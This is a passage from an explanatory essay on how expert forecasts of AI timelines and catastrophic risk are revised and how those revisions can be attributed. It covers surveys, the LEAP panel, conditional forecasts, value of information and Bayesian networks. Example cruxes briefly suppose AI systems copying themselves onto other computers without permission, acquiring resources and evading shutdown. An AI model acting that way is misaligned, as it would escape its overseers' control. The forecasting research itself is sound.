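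Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers expected many specific achievements sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The expected date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. They suggested that this might reflect recent advances in language models, which is sensible but is still the organisers' guess about the respondents' reasons.

### How much the wording matters

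AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. Both questions should lead to the same curve, but in 2022 answers to the first put a 50% chance at 29 years and answers to the second put it at 46. This 17-year gap is larger than the change in the forecast between that survey and the next. In 2023 researchers put a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better than people at 2047, and a 50% chance of every *occupation* becoming fully automatable at 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks.

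Wording effects of this size cast doubt on the level of any single estimate, but they can't explain a revision if the wording stays the same. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random in each survey, so the later dates from one and the earlier dates from the other should affect every survey about equally. The effects become misleading when an organiser rewrites a question between rounds, or when a newspaper compares surveys by different organisations.

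Answers about extinction are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

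Medians of small probabilities can also mislead because people favour round numbers. In the 2022 survey, the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016. But 48% of respondents gave 10% or more. If another 2% or 3% of respondents had moved up to 10%, the median would have doubled. So opinion may have changed considerably even if the median stays at 5%, and a jump to 10% might mean only that a few dozen people changed their answers.

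### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly for three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants receive five or six questions roughly once a month, with background information and the rules for judging the answers. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations can win prizes.

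Unlike panellists in Delphi and IDEA, LEAP panellists answer each question once per survey and do not discuss it. The organisers left out discussion because debate had generally failed to settle disagreements in their earlier projects, including an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people with opposing views looked for the source of their disagreement. This helps with attribution because panellists don't see one another's numbers during a survey and can't drift towards them. They can still read the published results before they next answer the same question.

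The number of expert panellists who completed a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, and by a further 4% in the third. The organisers weight the remaining answers so that the panel resembles the people they first invited in age, experience, employer and several other respects. For example, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Correcting for this made no meaningful difference to the results. Weighting can keep the panel's known characteristics steady from wave to wave, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as how closely someone follows the news about AI.

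The first repeated question came in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium"), and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040, as they had nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers for the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and for the public.

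| Group | Average level, Wave 1 | Average level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Because the same people answered both times, new members cannot have caused the rise. This design improves on the AI Impacts surveys and shows fairly clearly that the experts changed their minds, though not by much. The superforecasters changed theirs about twice as much.

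Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, because people often answer the same question differently on different days, even if nothing has happened in between. Random changes should go up about as often as down, so the four-percentage-point excess of increases over decreases is better evidence of a shared cause than the 26% who moved by more than one level. Asking some panellists the same question twice within a fortnight would show how much movement to expect from noise alone.

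The post's title refers to updated timelines, but its only comparison concerns AI's impact by 2040. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That question was new and used a particular definition of AGI, so there is no earlier LEAP figure to compare it with.

The post does not explain the higher impact forecasts. It refers readers to a separate analysis of the panellists' written reasons, which are LEAP's most promising material for attribution. In the first three waves, experts wrote an average of 92 words about each forecast. One panellist's optimism about AI doing original mathematics was "revised upward significantly since the Bubeck announcement", apparently a post in August 2025 by the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck about the company's GPT-5 model. The panellist links the revision to a dated event and gives its direction, but not its size.

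Most reasons of this kind, though, explain why a forecast is high or low, not why it changed. Among panellists with high forecasts for mathematics, many cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven prize problems had been solved in 25 years. The second argument was just as true a year earlier, so it can't explain a revision. To find out what caused a revision, LEAP could ask panellists for a new number, then show them their old forecast and reasons and ask what had changed. The new number would come first because seeing the old forecast would tempt panellists to repeat it.

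### The METR result of 8 May

METR happened to publish a new result while LEAP's Wave 8 survey was open, which gave LEAP a chance to measure the effect of a single finding. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured for any AI system was 1.5 hours. Panellists predicted the record as of the end of 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was nearly all the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

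The Forecasting Research Institute notes the coincidence but does not compare the answers that came in before and after the result. A simple comparison would be misleading, because people who answer a survey in its last three days may differ from those who answer promptly. The impact question allows a better comparison, of how much each person's answer changed, because their earlier answers were recorded. Suppose panellists who answered before 8 May had raised their answers by an average of 0.2 levels since Wave 1, and those who answered afterwards had raised theirs by 0.3. The extra 0.1 would estimate the effect of METR's result, assuming that early and late respondents would otherwise have changed their answers by the same amount.

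The estimate would probably be too low, because some late respondents would not have heard the news. The time-horizon question helps identify them. Anyone who predicted after 8 May that the year-end record would be below 3.1 hours almost certainly did not know that an AI system had already exceeded that. With only a few days of answers, the comparison might still be too imprecise to be useful, but it requires only knowing when each person responded.

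The following LEAP wave included questions about risk itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, from any source and from AI directly. If the institute repeats these questions, it can report how the same people's risk estimates change.

The LEAP survey would need to keep the meaning of its questions fixed as well as the words. In Wave 1, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute running the survey first reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. Someone who sees a 51% chance that everyone will call progress rapid, and a 49% chance that nobody will,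 could reasonably predict a share of 100%. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. If a later wave asked for the probability directly, any difference from 23% would partly come from the change of question.

### Whether people know what changed their minds

Asking panellists what caused a revision assumes that they know. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often do not know the causes of their own judgments. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

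Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. They supported this by describing several experiments to outsiders, who guessed roughly the same reasons as the participants had given. Before reading panellists' explanations, the organisers of a forecasting panel could similarly ask outsiders to guess them from a list of the year's AI news. If the guesses closely match the explanations, the explanations may contain little that the panellists knew about themselves and the outsiders did not.

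Critics soon replied that the experiments were unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers could see an influence only by comparing groups under different conditions, while each participant had experienced just one condition. They also thought people may have better access to their reasoning on tasks that are new and interesting to them. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose the last pair of stockings. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair, the last pair seemed better because of its position, and they chose it because it seemed better. They would have reported the immediate cause of their choice correctly but missed the effect of position.

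In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while working on a problem or immediately afterwards. Explanations requested later are much less reliable, because people fill gaps in their memory with inference. On this view, a forecaster who records a changed estimate and the reason for it on the day it changes is a reasonably good source. A panellist who tries to explain nine months of drift is a poor one, as is a forecaster like Lifland, who could no longer say why his AGI median had moved in 2024.

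Memory of the old estimate is unreliable too. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. A panellist who misremembers an old forecast in this way will report a smaller revision than the true one, and sometimes none. LEAP avoids this problem because it keeps the original numbers.

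Forecasting AI is slow and deliberate, so it is closer to the tasks on which the critics expected people to do well than to choosing stockings. It seems reasonable to believe a panellist who says a benchmark result was one reason they raised their estimate. A claim that the result added four percentage points deserves much less trust, because the panellist would have to know what they would have believed without it.

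An experiment can estimate such amounts without relying on introspection. LEAP's organisers have already varied the default answers and the order of options in their questionnaires to test the effect on forecasts, and they could vary evidence in the same way. Suppose they show a new METR result to a random half of 200 panellists before asking all of them for a risk estimate. If that half averages 24% and the other half 21%, seeing the result raised the average by about three points, give or take sampling error. The experiment has to run before the news spreads, because panellists who already know the result will not react to seeing it again, and those who follow AI most closely will usually be the first to know.

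## Stating in advance what would change the estimate

If forecasters say beforehand what would change their estimate, they don't have to reconstruct the reasons for a revision. They can do this with conditional forecasts, which are probabilities stated in advance for the case where another event does or doesn't happen. For example, a forecaster might write that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but would be 20% if an AI system copied itself onto another company's computers without permission.

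Suppose this happens in June, and the forecaster publishes 20% in July. The forecaster named the event in January, and so could not have chosen it to fit the July revision. Someone who first explains the revision in July can choose from six months of news, and may pick whatever sounds most respectable. The January statement also gives the size of the effect, which people judge poorly in hindsight.

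This is strong evidence that the event caused the revision, but not proof. Another finding might have come out in June and caused it instead. The forecaster might also have moved to exactly 20% to look consistent, in which case the event did cause the revision, but partly because the forecaster wanted to keep a promise.

### Coherent conditional forecasts

A forecaster who gives a conditional forecast for one outcome has implicitly given one for the other. The current estimate must be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

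current estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

Suppose the event in the example has a 30% chance. Then 10% = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × *x*, where *x* is the estimate if the event doesn't happen, so *x* is about 5.7%. A forecaster who would rise to 20% if the event happened but stay at 10% if it didn't is contradicting the original estimate.

The three numbers can also be inconsistent. The chance of the event times the estimate if it happens cannot exceed the current estimate, because the catastrophes that follow the event are only some of all possible catastrophes. Here the product is 6%, which is below the current estimate of 10%. If the event had a 60% chance, the product would be 12%, and one of the three numbers would have to change. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built this check into their survey for *Conditional Trees* and asked forecasters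 to revise any answers that failed it.

The same condition limits how much a confident person can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot coherently assign more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

In the example, the estimate has a 30% chance of rising by 10 points and a 70% chance of falling by 4.3. The expected change is zero, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 6 points.

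The estimate should fall gradually while the event hasn't happened, because it could still happen at any time before the deadline. Suppose the 30% chance is spread evenly over three years and the timing of the event makes no difference to the risk. After one year without the event, the chance that it will happen by the deadline is 20/90, or 22%, and the estimate should be 8.9%. After two years it should be 7.5%, and after three, 5.7%. A fall to 8.9% after a first year without the event therefore needs no other explanation.

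### Value of information

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. An event that would double an estimate is still a poor choice for a list of cruxes if it almost certainly won't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ranks questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to change an estimate. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event, then

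value of information = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With natural logarithms, *D* is 0.044 for the move from 10% to 20% and 0.012 for the move to 5.7%. The value of information is 0.3 × 0.044 + 0.7 × 0.012, or about 0.022. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.325, the maximum possible for this forecaster. The question therefore has 6.7% of the maximum value, whichever base is used for the logarithm.

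The percentage is also better for comparing people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. *D* is about nine times larger for the second change, but when each *D* is divided by its own maximum, the result is about six times larger for the first.

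Value of information helps a publisher choose questions before anyone knows the answers, but it does not measure how much an answer contributed to a revision. In the example, the event adds 10 points to the estimate if it happens, whether its chance had been 30% or 3%.

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts would produce more informative questions than those already on forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or on risks to human survival and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then usually asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise that estimate a lot. Staff turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

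Eight skilled forecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, along with guesses at the answers concerned experts would give, to choose a shorter list of questions to consider for about 20 minutes each. They later asked the forecasters about the most popular AI questions on two websites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

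The best interview question for 2030, worth 3.55% of the maximum, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs, or restrict their movement or internet access. The best website question, worth 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

The nine-fold figure probably overstates the method's advantage. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had already been selected for informativeness, while the website questions were chosen for popularity. There were also only eight forecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%. Many of the high averages came from one person with a strong opinion, and for every question, at least one forecaster would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

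A separate group of 11 experts worried about AI risk also rated some of the questions. They found those resolving between 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those resolving by 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.63% of the maximum. This suggests that a list of questions written this year would explain little of next year's revision.

### An eight-week debate about AI risk

The eight forecasters had taken part in the institute's adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

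For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's main arguments fairly accurately.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not credit their updates to the project's arguments, though someone who saw only these numbers would probably conclude that the debate had made the concerned group less worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans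 arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason.

Even the three who cited the public response did not all revise their estimates for the same kind of reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had left out. The first revision came largely from news and the second at least partly from a better model, although a simple list of reasons would put both under "policy".

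The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. The table gives the median answers to five of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may be incoherent even if every participant's own answers were coherent.

| Event (by 2030) | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
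|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
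| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The first question was the best at bringing the two sides together, and its answer is expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the disagreement concerns events after 2030, so nothing that happens by then could settle much of it. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

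Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who currently agree with that group would change their minds. This kind of crux doesn't help much with attribution. If the five researchers halve their estimates and a concerned participant follows them, readers will know whose opinion changed but not what evidence about AI changed it. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants meant that their peers would change their minds only if something important had come to light. That seems right, but the forecast doesn't identify what that would be.

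The uninformative questions are also useful. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from fast US economic growth, or from a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release. If a participant who said growth would not change their estimate later attributes a revision to it, the earlier answer will be a reason to doubt the explanation.

### Whether people update as they said they would

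Most of these questions will resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but some of the events could happen sooner. One apparently has, because the mathematics question covers the Millennium Prize Problems, and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. Under the study's rules, a panel of experts decides whether an AI system supplied the key pieces of a solution.

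This is one of the least useful questions for testing whether people update as stated. The concerned group's medians differ by about 4 points between the two outcomes, and the sceptics' by 0.02. A participant's estimate today would also reflect three and a half years of other news, which could easily hide changes that small. The test requires estimates from just before and just after the event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's public *adversarial-collab* repository includes each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, which are the records needed to test whether forecasters update as they expected. McCaslin and colleagues proposed running that test once questions begin to resolve in 2030. Until someone does, the evidence comes from the project's two months.

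Some of that evidence is discouraging. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates substantially when policymakers began paying attention to AI. In the ten-minute forecasts, the group's median risk was 20% if the US adopted at least four of 12 listed policy ideas, and 23% if it didn't. In the hour-long version, which required five of the ideas, the medians were 18% and 28%. The participants may therefore have been less inconsistent than they seemed, especially since greater political attention is not the same as adopting particular policies.

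The conditional forecasts also changed before any event had occurred. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate if it didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A publisher who wants to use conditional forecasts as evidence of what caused an estimate to change should give forecasters more than ten minutes to make them.

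People may also depart from a conditional forecast for good reasons, because the event can differ from what they imagined. If a question asks about an AI system that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies a government, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory test that only technically counts. Both could respond sensibly to the real event and still arrive at estimates different from the ones they forecast. If the question describes the event more precisely, a departure from the forecast is more likely to mean that the forecaster's reasoning has changed.

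The wording must also make clear what else the forecaster should assume. A law on AI safety might reduce risk, but governments might pass it only because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore expect higher risk if the law passed, while believing that the law itself would help. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way, taking the event as a sign of what else had happened. Such a forecast predicts how the estimate would move, but the effect of the alarming news is attributed to the law.

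### Kokotajlo's list of December 2025

Kokotajlo made a less formal list in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post. It named four kinds of evidence that would change his timelines:

- If benchmark trends, especially time horizons, kept their pace or accelerated, he would expect AI sooner. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.
- A reliable trend in coding uplift would make him re-estimate the model's parameters, and possibly rebuild the model around uplift.
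- If AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, he would expect AI sooner. If it only doubled or did worse, he would expect it later.
- Better data on how steeply AI systems' performance rises over time, compared with people's, could move him a lot in either direction.

The first three kinds of evidence on the list reappeared in 2026. In April he shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, which was the largest identifiable part of a revision of about a year and a half. The announcement also mentioned Anthropic's revenue. In August the group added methods based on coding uplift and on revenue. Because the list came before these changes, readers have good reason to believe that these kinds of evidence mattered to him and that he did not pick them afterwards to justify earlier dates.

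The list has much less information about size, and doesn't include how many months a faster trend would take off the forecast. The same post does contain one useful pair of dates: if time horizons doubled at a steady rate, his model put the Automated Coder in 2034, or in 2030 if each doubling took about four months, the figure he adopted in April. But he preferred a version of the model in which doublings speed up, and gave no such pair for that version, so readers could not have calculated the April revision in advance.

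The revenue test was also loose. AI companies' revenue was already growing about 4.1-fold a year, so growth at the same rate would have counted as evidence for earlier dates. That makes sense only if he had expected growth to slow. By April, most of the year covered by the test was still to come.

Several of the later reasons were not on the list, which he had warned was far from complete. The biggest was his cut to the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. In December he had said he did not know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or one of 100 years would be needed, but he did not say what evidence would settle the question. The list also left out a new version of METR's measure and the opinions of other forecasters and of AI company researchers.

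He also wrote in December that he had private information, that he expected it to make his timelines somewhat shorter, and that he would return to it within about three months. Expected changes should balance, so this was coherent only if he thought a small move towards earlier dates was likely and a large move towards later dates was possible but unlikely. This rule holds for the probability of arrival by a given year, but only roughly for a median date. He did not describe the case in which his dates would move later, and the four main reasons given in April do not refer to the private information.

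### Overlapping cruxes and surprises

Conditional forecasts about single events don't show how the estimate should change if several occur together. Suppose a forecaster at 10% would move to 20% after either of two events alone. Each event then has a Bayes factor of 2.25. If the events are independent evidence, both together should raise the estimate to 36%. If the second adds no information to the first, the estimate should stay at 20%. The published forecasts are consistent with both cases, so they can't explain a revision to 30%.

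Rapid progress in AI would lengthen time horizons, raise coding uplift and increase revenue, so three of Kokotajlo's four items would tend to move together. The adversarial collaboration asked about one event at a time, and the institute acknowledges it does not know how participants would respond to combinations.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to fill this gap. They took four of the most informative questions and asked the superforecasters for the chance of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and for the risk of extinction in each case. This gives a complete set of conditional forecasts, but each extra question doubles the number of combinations. A publisher could reasonably ask only about pairs of events that seem likely to occur together.

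A list of questions written in advance can't cover every event that might change an estimate. In May 2023, leading figures in AI signed a public statement about its risks, and one concerned participant cited it when lowering an estimate from 60% to 30%. None of the project's questions had asked about such a statement. For the median participant, even the best listed question was worth only 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics, so it captured little of what could change their minds.

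A list can still show how much of a revision was a surprise. Suppose a publisher estimates the risk at 10% and says a listed event would raise it to 20%. The event happens, and the next estimate is 26%. The advance forecast accounts for 10 of the 16 points. The other 6 came from something not on the list or from a stronger reaction than the forecaster expected, and the publisher can ask the forecaster which it was while they still remember.

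## Revisions in Bayesian networks

A forecaster who has said how they would revise an estimate after each of several events may still not know how to revise it if the events occur together. A Bayesian network can calculate revisions for these combinations from a fairly short list of numbers. The network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with probabilities attached, and a finding about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised these networks in the 1980s, and people have since used them in medical diagnosis, fault detection and insurance.

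### Two tests and a possible leak

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has some dangerous capability, and gives the system two tests. If it has the capability, each test comes out positive 90% of the time. If it lacks the capability, the results depend on whether the test answers leaked into its training data, which the evaluator thinks is 25% likely. Each test then comes out positive 90% of the time with a leak and 10% of the time without one.

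The network has four variables, called nodes: the capability, the leak and the two test results. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first. Arrows run from the capability and the leak to each test result. The capability and the leak have no incoming arrows, so they need only their starting probabilities of 20% and 25%. Each test result needs a conditional probability table, with a row for every combination of its causes' values.

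| Capability | Answers leaked | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 90% |
| Present | No | 90% |
| Absent | Yes | 90% |
| Absent | No | 10% |

No arrow joins the two tests. This means that someone who already knew about the capability and the leak would learn nothing about one result from the other. The probability of any complete combination is therefore a product:

P(capability) × P(leak) × P(test 1 given capability and leak) × P(test 2 given capability and leak)

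To update the network, the evaluator discards every combination that conflicts with the findings and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 100%. The table shows this for 10,000 imaginary AI systems.

| | At the start | After one positive | After two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, leak | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Capability, no leak | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| No capability, leak | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
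| No capability, no leak | 6,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Systems remaining | 10,000 | 4,200 | 3,300 |
| Chance of the capability | 20% | 43% | 49% |

The second positive result adds only six points because most systems that test positive the first time without having the capability are ones whose answers leaked, and these will usually test positive again. The two results also raise the probability of a leak from 25% to 54% and then 61%, although nobody has looked for one.

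Suppose the evaluator searches the training data and establishes that nothing leaked. Of the 1,275 systems that remain, 1,215 have the capability, so the estimate rises to 95%. If the search had found a leak, the estimate would have returned to 20%, because the tests would have been worthless.

An evaluator who overlooked the possible leak might treat the tests as independent. Overall, a system without the capability tests positive 30% of the time, so each positive has a Bayes factor of 3. Two positives would move the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. The network gives 49% for the same results because it includes a shared cause of error.

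### Three findings and a 75-point rise

The three findings together raised the estimate from 20% to 95%. How much each one contributed depends on which others are already in the network.

| Finding | Added alone | Added in order of arrival | Removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First positive | 23 points | 23 points | 26 points |
| Second positive | 23 points | 6 points | 26 points |
| No leak | 0 points | 46 points | 46 points |
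| Total | 46 points | 75 points | 98 points |

Finding no leak doesn't change the estimate on its own, because a system whose answers didn't leak is no more likely to have the capability. After two positive tests, it raises the estimate by 46 points because it removes the main innocent explanation for those results. A publisher could truthfully write that the estimate would be 46 points lower without the search, and 26 points lower if either one of the tests were left out. But these figures add up to 98 points (46 + 26 + 26), while the estimate rose by only 75, because the findings support one another and the sum counts that support more than once.

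Log-odds solve the problem for independent findings but not here, because the search's Bayes factor depends on the test results. It is 1 alone, 3 after one positive test and 21 after two. Shapley values add up to the total, with about 26 points for each test and 24 for the search, but these nearly equal shares don't show that the search matters only if a test was positive. It would help readers more to explain briefly that the tests were hard to interpret until the evaluator ruled out a leak.

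The network's advantage is that anyone who has it can check all this. Three findings can form eight sets of evidence, and the network gives an estimate for each.

A published network also lets readers distinguish new findings from changes of opinion about the network itself. If, before searching, the evaluator raises the probability of a leak from 25% to 50%, the estimate after two positives falls from 49% to 33%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the AI system. A reader who compares the old and new versions can see that the evaluator changed a starting probability but not the list of findings.

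### SaferAI's models of cyber damage

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method that the research organisation SaferAI developed for estimating harm from AI with Bayesian networks. For deliberate misuse, they estimate yearly harm as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate these factors for a world without AI, mostly from historical data, and then estimate how AI would change them.

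The modellers use a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to link AI to the factors. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts what a factor's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. The answers are conditional forecasts, made before any AI system has reached the harder levels. Suppose the experts put the chance of a successful attack at 10% if AI can solve the third task and 15% if it can solve the fourth. When a new AI system solves the fourth, the change in this factor raises expected damage by half, and anyone with the experts' answers can check the calculation.

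SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in 2025. It invited 43 security experts, and nine accepted. They provided estimates for one scenario, attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert had to give about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five invented experts.

The modellers then fitted a probability distribution to each expert's range and drew many random sets of values, taking each set from a single expert. They calculated the yearly damage with no AI, with the best AI systems of October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. In most scenarios, damage was higher with the 2025 systems than with no AI, and highest with the hypothetical system. SaferAI calls these results illustrative and warns against treating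 them as forecasts.

The networks mostly work in one direction, from benchmark scores to damage. SaferAI simplified the dependencies so much that a user who learns that one step of an attack succeeded can't work out the chance of success at another. The modellers also have no rule for revising the experts' estimates when real damage differs from the prediction. Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model's parameters and variables if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears. Any resulting revision would rest on the reviewers' judgement, so they would need to explain it separately.

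### Shares of a risk and shares of a revision

SaferAI used Shapley values to divide the added risk from AI among the four factors. This explains why the estimate with AI is higher than the estimate without it. The gap between the two estimates is not a revision, because both come from the same model at the same time.

Suppose the first edition of a report finds that AI makes attackers four times as numerous and success twice as likely. Risk is then eight times what it would be without AI. That is three doublings, two from the number of attackers and one from the chance of success. The next edition keeps the estimate for attackers but finds that AI makes success four times as likely, so risk is sixteen times the level without AI. Each factor now accounts for two of the four doublings, or half of the added risk. But the revision from eight to sixteen came entirely from the chance of success.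 A reader who used the new shares to explain the revision would attribute half of it to the number of attackers, for which the estimate hadn't changed.

Knowing which factor changed doesn't identify the evidence that changed it. The chance of success might be higher because a new AI system solved a harder task, or because the experts changed their minds about what solving the old task implied. SaferAI could separate these causes by running the network with the new score and the experts' old answers, then running it again with their new answers.

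SaferAI reports the shares as percentages whose absolute values add up to 100. If AI quadruples one factor and halves another, risk doubles, and the shares are +67% and −33%. The same shares can also result from much larger or smaller changes, so a reader also needs the total change in risk.

Some of SaferAI's negative shares may reflect how the estimates were made more than the effect of AI. In two scenarios, estimated damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI systems of 2025. The simulated experts thought the tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for the no-AI estimates. If the no-AI range included a small chance of enormous damage, and the experts' ranges left it out, the average would fall. Estimates could shift in the same way between two editions of a report if the publisher changed how it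 asked for ranges.

Critics of SaferAI's approach have suggested asking experts to estimate total damage directly. The experts could then allow for effects that the model leaves out, such as companies spending more on defence as their losses grow. SaferAI's modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a direct estimate wouldn't show where the risk comes from. They concede that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

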